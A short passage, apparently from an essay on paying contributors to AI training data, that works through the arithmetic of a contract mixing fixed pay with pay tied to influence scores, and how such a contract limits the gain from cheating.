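A mixed contract reduces the reward for cheating but keeps some reward for contribution. Suppose 75% of pay is fixed and 25% depends on influence. An attack that multiplies influence pay by 1.9 would then raise a $1,000 income by $225, instead of the $900 it would add if all pay depended on influence. But a contributor whose work is worth four times the average would earn only 1.75 times the average pay. A collective could start with a small variable share and increase it if retraining tests show that the influence scores match real contributions.
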